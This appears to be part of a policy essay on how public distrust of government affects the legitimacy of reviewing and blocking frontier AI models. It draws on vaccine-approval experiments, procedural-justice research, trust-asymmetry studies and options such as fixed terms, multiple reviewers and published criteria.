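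Each person would then see one of four proposals, chosen at random and identical except for the reviewer. The reviewer could be an office in the Commerce Department, an agency whose head the president couldn't freely dismiss, an auditor hired by the developer, or an auditor assigned by the government. Each proposal would state its drawbacks, such as a month's delay and two safe models blocked in every 100, and people could answer that they didn't know. A second random split could vary whether the reviewer can block a release or only publish its findings.

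If comparative trust explains the puzzle, people who rate the government poorly should support a Commerce Department veto mainly when they rate the developers even lower. If people just want a second check, those who prefer the developers' judgment should also support government testing, but their support should fall when the government gets a veto. If most people are agreeing with whatever the pollster offers, changing the reviewer or the price should have little effect on support.

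Verasight has used this kind of random split in a question about transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Among Republicans, support was 59 per cent when the question named no politician and 48 per cent when it named Senator Bernie Sanders. Pollsters could similarly describe the Commerce Department office as part of the Trump administration to half of the people shown the proposal involving that office.

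The survey would need about 6,300 people, roughly 1,570 for each of the four reviewers, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two of them. It would need more to compare people with different levels of trust. The AI Policy Institute interviewed 1,007 people. Repeating the survey under the next president would show whether support for a veto follows the party in power, as confidence in the government did between 2024 and 2026.

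## How distrust affects the legitimacy of oversight

Most Americans want a check on frontier models, but most also doubt the government that would hold a veto over their release. That doubt could weaken the check. People might ignore the testers' findings, legislators might refuse to fund the regulator, developers might fight its decisions or move abroad, and each new president might undo the last one's work. The evidence for these dangers is patchy, and most of it comes from vaccines, food safety and policing.

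### What distrust does and what people suppose it does

People seem to act on distrust when officials ask something of them personally. PsyPost's *Mistrust of public institutions is a stronger predictor of vaccine hesitancy* describes an American survey in which 72 per cent of respondents had received at least one COVID-19 shot, but only 49 per cent of those who mistrusted public health institutions had. Mistrustful people made up about 42 per cent of the sample, so the rate among the rest must have been about 90 per cent. The gap doesn't prove that distrust stopped people from getting vaccinated, because some may have disliked the vaccine for other reasons and then come to distrust the officials who recommended it.

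Public distrust should do less direct damage to a government's power to block an AI model than it did to vaccination. A vaccine protects people only if they agree to take it, while a block binds a few companies and protects even people who think the regulator is a fraud. Distrust would do more damage to warnings than to blocks. If testers found that a model already on sale could break into hospital networks, thousands of hospitals would have to believe the testers and act.

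Developers objected to the government's decisions in June 2026 but obeyed them, probably more because they feared penalties than because they respected the officials' right to decide. Fear may be less effective at getting companies to volunteer information, which American testing still depends on. But no developer is known to have withdrawn from testing because it distrusted the testers.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the Fable 5 cut-off encouraged other countries to want their own models or to rely on open ones. Its examples include a British industrial coalition that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model and Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's open Qwen models. But it also mentions Latam-GPT, a Latin American model announced in February, four months before the cut-off, so the June restrictions may have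 strengthened the trend but didn't start it.

Legislators might underfund a body they distrust, which would make it perform badly and give everyone a better reason to distrust it. The American testing centre is short of money, but Representative Obernolte dropped his proposal for a larger budget because he was unsure what it needed, not because he distrusted it. Distrust of the state may influence other members of Congress, though no one can tell their reasons from their votes.

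On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Less than a year and a half later, he signed his own order inviting developers to submit models for testing. Distrust could explain the revocation, but so could ordinary disagreement about policy. Either way, frequent reversals can make expert advice look partisan. A health worker quoted in *The CDC's management and COVID-19 vaccine recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic* thought official vaccine advice appeared to "change based on political party holding office".

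### Why distrustful people ask for more regulation

In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Aghion, Algan and colleagues tried to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. In their model, families raise their children to be either civic or uncivic. Only uncivic people harm others when they start a business, for instance by polluting. People then vote on whether entrepreneurs should need permission to start one. The officials who grant permission come from the same population, so some are uncivic and take bribes.

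A simplified version shows why voters might still want such officials. Suppose that everyone could start a business, that profits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each uncivic owner does harm *e* to society. If *α* is the share of people who are civic, free entry is better than having no businesses at all only if:

½ > (1 − *α*) × *e*

The left side is the average profit and the right side is the average harm. If *e* is 2, free entry is worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of people are civic. Below that level, voters are better off with corrupt officials than with no officials, because anyone who would earn less than the bribe doesn't start a business.

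The full model has two stable outcomes because people's expectations of each other are self-fulfilling. If people expect others to be civic, they vote for few rules, see little corruption and have reason to be civic themselves. If they expect the opposite, they vote for heavy regulation, meet corrupt officials and see no point in being civic.

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries and found that distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in how many steps it took to open a business legally. The link didn't hold among poor countries. In their data on individuals, people with no confidence in major companies scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for more government responsibility, a small but statistically clear difference. People with no confidence in civil servants were not significantly more likely to want this, although they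 were a little more likely to see competition as harmful.

Wanting more government was associated mainly with distrust of other people and of companies. In former communist countries, though, people who distrusted the government itself were about three percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, and those who distrusted foreign companies were about eight points more likely. This fits the American polls on AI, in which people doubt the government but choose it over the companies when they must pick one.

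The model is better at explaining why people want an AI regulator than at justifying a corrupt one. In the model, bribes keep out entrepreneurs with small profits, which reduces total harm. But the few frontier AI developers are all rich enough to pay whatever a corrupt official demanded. A corrupt regulator might therefore approve a careless large company while blocking a careful start-up that couldn't pay.

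### Fair procedure and unwelcome decisions

The psychologist Tom Tyler has long argued that an authority's legitimacy depends heavily on whether it seems to have decided fairly. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, he divides fairness into how an authority decides and how it treats people. A fair authority listens to those affected, applies its rules neutrally, treats people with respect and gives them reason to trust its motives. *What is procedural justice?* adds the chance to correct errors to this list, and finds that people's idea of fairness depends more on the situation than on who they are.

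Most research on this theory concerns people's dealings with courts, managers and the police. Tyler's *Governing amid Diversity* extended it to Congress with two experiments and a survey, which compared the influence of fair lawmaking with that of agreeing with the result. Judging Congress is closer to the position of someone who reads in the news that the government has blocked a model, because that person never meets the regulator and has to judge its fairness from a distance.

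Researchers disagree about whether fair treatment by the police causes people to obey the law. People who already respect the law may rate the police more favourably. *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep's 2020 review of the newer studies, still found a lack of evidence that fairer treatment leads people to comply. *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a thesis that draws on a randomised trial in Scotland and several experiments, does find that fair treatment has a causal role. But most of its experiments used paid online volunteers, and it is easier to say on a questionnaire that you will obey the law than to obey it.

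The theory probably applies best to developers, who deal with officials directly. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to act on what it says was only verbal evidence, while OpenAI had weeks of discussion. Both companies complied, so the two cases can't show that fairer treatment produced more compliance. They do show that a small change in procedure can be enough for a company to be heard. A day's notice and a written description of the jailbreak would have let Anthropic run its comparison with weaker models before the shutdown instead of after it.

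### How trust is lost

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that bad news about a nuclear power plant affected people's trust much more than good news did. He called this the asymmetry principle, and one of his explanations was that failures are visible events while successes usually aren't. This problem would be severe for a body that reviews AI models, because when it blocks a dangerous model there is no event to see, and nobody can be sure the model would have caused harm.

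The asymmetry can also be rational. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful reviewer lets a disaster through in one of every 100 reviews and a careless one in ten of every 100, and that you think your reviewer is equally likely to be either. One disaster multiplies the odds that the reviewer is careless by ten, so your confidence that the reviewer is careful falls from 50 per cent to about 9. A review without a disaster raises the odds that the reviewer is careful by only a tenth (0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1). You would need about 24 of them in a row to return to 50 per cent, which would take more than a year at 20 models a year.

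People's existing opinions limit this effect. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust in the regulation of genetically modified (GM) food. Bad events again had more effect than good ones. But people with firm views for or against GM food mostly interpreted events to fit those views, while the asymmetry remained among people in the middle. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) likewise found in two surveys that the effect of news depended on both people's initial trust and whether the news was good or bad.

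People's trust in a regulator may mainly reflect how they feel about the technology it regulates. In *Trust in risk regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) used three sets of British data on GM food to compare two explanations. The first was that people accept the technology because they trust the regulator, and the second was that their trust in the regulator expresses their general feeling about the technology. The data fitted the second explanation better. If AI is similar, people who dislike it might put little more trust in a testing centre because it is well run, and people who love it might still trust a centre that is run badly.

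### Trustworthiness instead of trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that institutions should try to be trustworthy, and give people the evidence to judge for themselves, rather than try to raise trust. In her view, trust is good only when people place it in those who deserve it, since many people trust successful fraudsters too. An AI regulator that followed her advice would focus more on whether outsiders could catch its mistakes than on its poll ratings.

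People can also rely on a regulator while staying sceptical of it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the dimensionality of trust in risk regulation*, studied attitudes to government policy on five risks. Answers about competence, care, fairness and openness grouped together as one dimension, general trust. Scepticism about how officials make and carry out policy was a separate dimension, so a person could score high on both. Poortinga and Pidgeon suggest that critical but involved citizens may often be better for a society than fully trusting ones.

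Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues (2004), in *Critical trust*, found similar mixed feelings about British safety regulators in 30 focus groups. The groups saw the Health and Safety Executive and the Railways Inspectorate very differently, even though the two were institutionally related. This is mildly encouraging for AI testers inside an unpopular government, since it suggests that people can judge one office separately from the organisation around it, though they must have heard of the office first.

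A regulator's good reputation can give it power, as Daniel Carpenter argued about the FDA in his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide gave the agency a reputation for protecting the public. Doctors, journalists and members of Congress came to respect its judgement, which made it risky for a drug company to fight the agency. Companies began to plan their research around what they thought the agency would want, long before it made any decision about their products. The agency also shaped how scientists thought about testing, including the now standard division of drug trials into phases.

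America's AI testers could gain some of this influence without a veto, for instance if companies everywhere adopted their guidance on measuring uplift. But the FDA already had legal power, and the birth defects abroad made its success easy to see. An AI reviewer may never be vindicated so clearly. Concern for its reputation can also make an agency defensive, giving officials another reason to delay a useful product.

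### Vaccine approval as a test of political pressure

The race to approve a COVID-19 vaccine before the 2020 presidential election comes closest to an experiment on how people react when they suspect political interference in a safety decision. By September 2020, 77 per cent of Americans thought a vaccine was likely to be approved before anyone fully understood its safety and effectiveness, according to a Pew survey cited in *COVID-19 vaccines*, a history of their development.

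Cummings (2020), in *Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows*, describes an experiment in which Yale researchers asked people how likely they were to get vaccinated if the government announced approval of the vaccine on 27 October (a week before the election), 10 November (a week after it) or 15 December. The October date lowered willingness by 4.2 percentage points compared with November. Among Democrats the drop was 8.2 points, a quarter of those who would otherwise have been willing.

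People's dislike of the October date seems to come mostly from the election rather than from the shorter time it allowed for testing. Waiting through the two weeks that included the election added about two points a week. Waiting five more weeks, from November to December, added only 1.7 points, or about a third of a point a week.

The second Yale experiment varied who spoke about the vaccine. Support from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious diseases, raised willingness to take it by 14.1 points compared with support from Trump. Republicans, Democrats and independents were all more willing when Fauci backed the vaccine than when he opposed it, though the effect was four times as large among Democrats. Trump's support raised confidence among Republicans about as much as Fauci's did, but sharply lowered it among Democrats.

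When people chose between vaccines, effectiveness mattered more than who recommended the vaccine or what type of approval it had. Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, asked 1,971 adults to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical vaccines whose features varied at random. Emergency authorisation instead of full FDA approval reduced the likelihood of choosing a vaccine by three percentage points. Compared with a recommendation from Trump, one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, increased it by nine points, while one from Joe Biden did not significantly increase it. Raising the vaccine's effectiveness from 50 to 90 per cent increased it by 16 points.

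Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that experts should always deliver the message. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (2021) found that 24 per cent of Trump voters who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine refused vaccination, compared with 35 per cent of those who saw no video. An excerpt from Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, made no difference. The effect of Trump's video on willingness to be vaccinated was only just statistically significant, but it makes sense that sceptics would listen to someone on their own side.

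*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 85,191 responses collected between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, Trump's endorsement widened the gap between the parties in willingness to get vaccinated. By April 2021, endorsements from Barack Obama and Biden made unvaccinated people less willing, including unvaccinated Democrats. Facts about the vaccine and official guidance didn't always increase willingness, but when they did, the increase was similar in both parties.

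All these experiments measured what people said they would do. Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, looked at what people did after the FDA upgraded the Pfizer vaccine from emergency authorisation to full approval on 23 August 2021. The researchers used earlier American trends and British vaccinations to estimate how many doses people would have received anyway. Over the next two weeks or so, total doses were 36 per cent higher than estimated but first doses were 16 per cent lower, so the increase came from people completing a course they had already begun.

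Even that increase may have had little to do with approval. People usually got their second dose three or four weeks after their first, so many of those who finished in late August had started before the announcement. Aaron Scherer and colleagues also found that approval didn't increase acceptance. According to Drug Topics' *COVID-19 Vaccine*, they raised the possibility in their research letter that people had changed what evidence they required. Someone who gives the lack of full approval as a reason for refusing a vaccine may find another reason once the vaccine is approved.

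Together, these studies suggest that visible political involvement can quickly damage confidence in a safety decision, while more rigorous official approval does little to change the minds of people who have already decided. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, announced that Anthropic's safeguards were adequate. The testing centre's scientists could have published the same conclusion with their evidence, and the vaccine experiments give some reason to think that more people would have believed them. However, a company choosing software may respond differently from a person deciding whether to get vaccinated.

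### Published criteria, written reasons and appeals

The FDA protected its vaccine decision partly by publishing a standard in advance. In October 2020 it told companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the last dose before seeking emergency authorisation. This standard made authorisation before the election practically impossible, and the White House had resisted it. The first authorisation came on 11 December. In the Yale experiment, moving approval from late October to mid-December raised willingness to be vaccinated by about six points, so the rule may have increased public confidence somewhat as well as improving the data.

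An AI regulator could similarly publish the level of hacking ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. A minister who wanted to spare a friendly company or punish a hostile one would then have to change the rule or visibly break it. Published criteria work less well when the evidence is ambiguous, because officials still have to interpret it. The criteria also need frequent updating, which gives officials new chances to favour someone.

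Written reasons have some direct experimental support. In 2014 Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues in Sweden reported experiments in which people read about decisions made in schools. Openness could make people more accepting of a decision, but carefully explaining a decision after making it behind closed doors worked about as well. Full openness did better only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate. School decisions are much less divisive than blocking a famous company's product, but the result is useful for a regulator that has to keep part of its work secret.

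Giving reasons also makes an appeal possible, because a court needs something to review. The chance to correct errors is one thing people look for in a fair procedure. It is less clear that a right of appeal makes the general public trust a regulator more, since few people know how they would appeal against anything. The main benefit is probably that officials write more careful decisions if they expect a judge to read them. Because lawsuits are slow, a small expert tribunal with a two-week deadline would help a developer more than a court would.

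### Fixed terms, several reviewers and citizens' panels

A fixed term is supposed to let an official disappoint the president without losing the job. The best-known evidence that such independence can change decisions comes from central banks. In a 1993 comparison of rich countries, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation. But countries that dislike inflation may also be the ones that choose independent banks, and the finding is little evidence about public trust.

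A fixed term does not guarantee an official's independence. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. The nuclear commissioner he dismissed in 2025 also had a fixed term. Congress can try to forbid such dismissals, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the single head of a consumer-finance agency. An AI regulator's independence would therefore depend on the courts as well as on its statute. Independence also makes it hard for voters to remove an official who turns out to be lax or captured.

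Another way to limit one official's power is to involve several reviewers. The effect depends on how they combine their votes. The table assumes that each reviewer performs like the weaker one in the earlier example, catching 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly blocking 5 per cent of safe ones, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for blocking a model | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
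|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 5% |
| Two reviewers must agree | 36% | 0.25% |
| Either of two reviewers can block | 84% | 9.75% |
| Two of three reviewers must agree | 65% | 0.7% |

Requiring two reviewers to agree on a block makes it much harder to block a safe model out of spite, but it lets through most of the dangerous ones. Letting either reviewer block a model does the reverse. A majority of three catches slightly more dangerous models than a single reviewer and blocks far fewer safe ones, but it needs three times the staff, which the American centre doesn't have. The gain shrinks if the reviewers use the same tests or answer to the same president, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

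The American states of California, Washington, Oregon and Nevada tried something like this in 2020, when they set up their own panel of scientists to review COVID-19 vaccines. The panel endorsed the Pfizer vaccine two days after the FDA authorised it, so the second review caused little delay. But the panel examined data that the company and the FDA had already gathered. A second reviewer running its own tests on an AI model would need access to the model and weeks of work.

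Citizens' panels could discuss how much risk is acceptable and how long a useful product should wait, though ordinary people can't easily judge whether a hacking test is sound. In the 2004 GM food study, Poortinga and Pidgeon identified consulting the public as one of the important conditions for maintaining trust in regulation. The others were labelling, making companies liable for damage, and having a test that could detect GM products.

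How organisers choose participants greatly affects how well a public debate represents public opinion. In 2003 the British government held a national debate on GM food that anyone could join. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues surveyed the wider public and found it more ambivalent than the participants, who were strongly opposed. Ireland avoided this problem in 2016 by choosing 99 citizens at random for an assembly whose first subject was abortion. They recommended liberalising the law, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's view was evidently not far from public opinion, although the vote doesn't show that the assembly persuaded anyone. If a government ignores a panel's advice, people will probably be more cynical than if it had never asked.

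### Secret tests and public reasons

Security testing requires some secrecy, which limits the openness that most of these remedies need. If officials publish the exact tasks in a hacking test, developers can train their models for those tasks, and a detailed description of a successful attack can help criminals. Intelligence agencies also have to protect their sources. But the secrecy that protects this information hides favouritism and incompetence just as effectively.

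RUSI accepts that governments may have good reason to examine models. Its main objection is to the hidden criteria. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but a published law sets out its powers, while the American threshold is classified. Lori Trahan made a similar complaint about the unpublished White House framework, telling Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer, who opposes heavy regulation, called the same arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". People can therefore agree on publishing the rules whether they want strong oversight or very little.

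Greater openness might not raise trust. In 2013 Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues reported experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which giving people more information about government had little effect on their trust and sometimes reduced it. People may expect a tidy process and find disagreement and doubt instead. O'Neill warned in her lectures that a flood of information can leave people less able to judge whom to believe.

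Surveys can overstate the effect of transparency. *Perceptions of the safety, development, and approval process* surveyed insured people in Texas and found that 92 per cent of those who considered the FDA's emergency authorisation process transparent planned to get a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 73 per cent of those who were neutral. But already wanting the vaccine may have led people to think better of the process, much as people's feelings about GM food seem to shape their trust in its regulators.

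Openness is still worthwhile if its purpose is to make officials behave better. A regulator that publishes its mistakes may become more trustworthy even if the public trusts it less. It could publish the kinds of danger it tests for, the level of danger that would block a release, whether a review took place, the result and a summary of the reasons, while keeping the exact test tasks and any intelligence secret. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes much of this. Its report on Mythos Preview gave success rates and described the kind of network the model attacked, without giving readers a way to repeat the attack.

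Somebody outside the agency would still have to check the secret part. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of a person who can't see it. An AI tribunal could give a developer the same help. But once the advocates have seen the evidence, they can't freely discuss the case with the person they represent. That could be a serious handicap in a dispute about a model, since the developer's own engineers may be the people best able to spot a flaw in a secret test.
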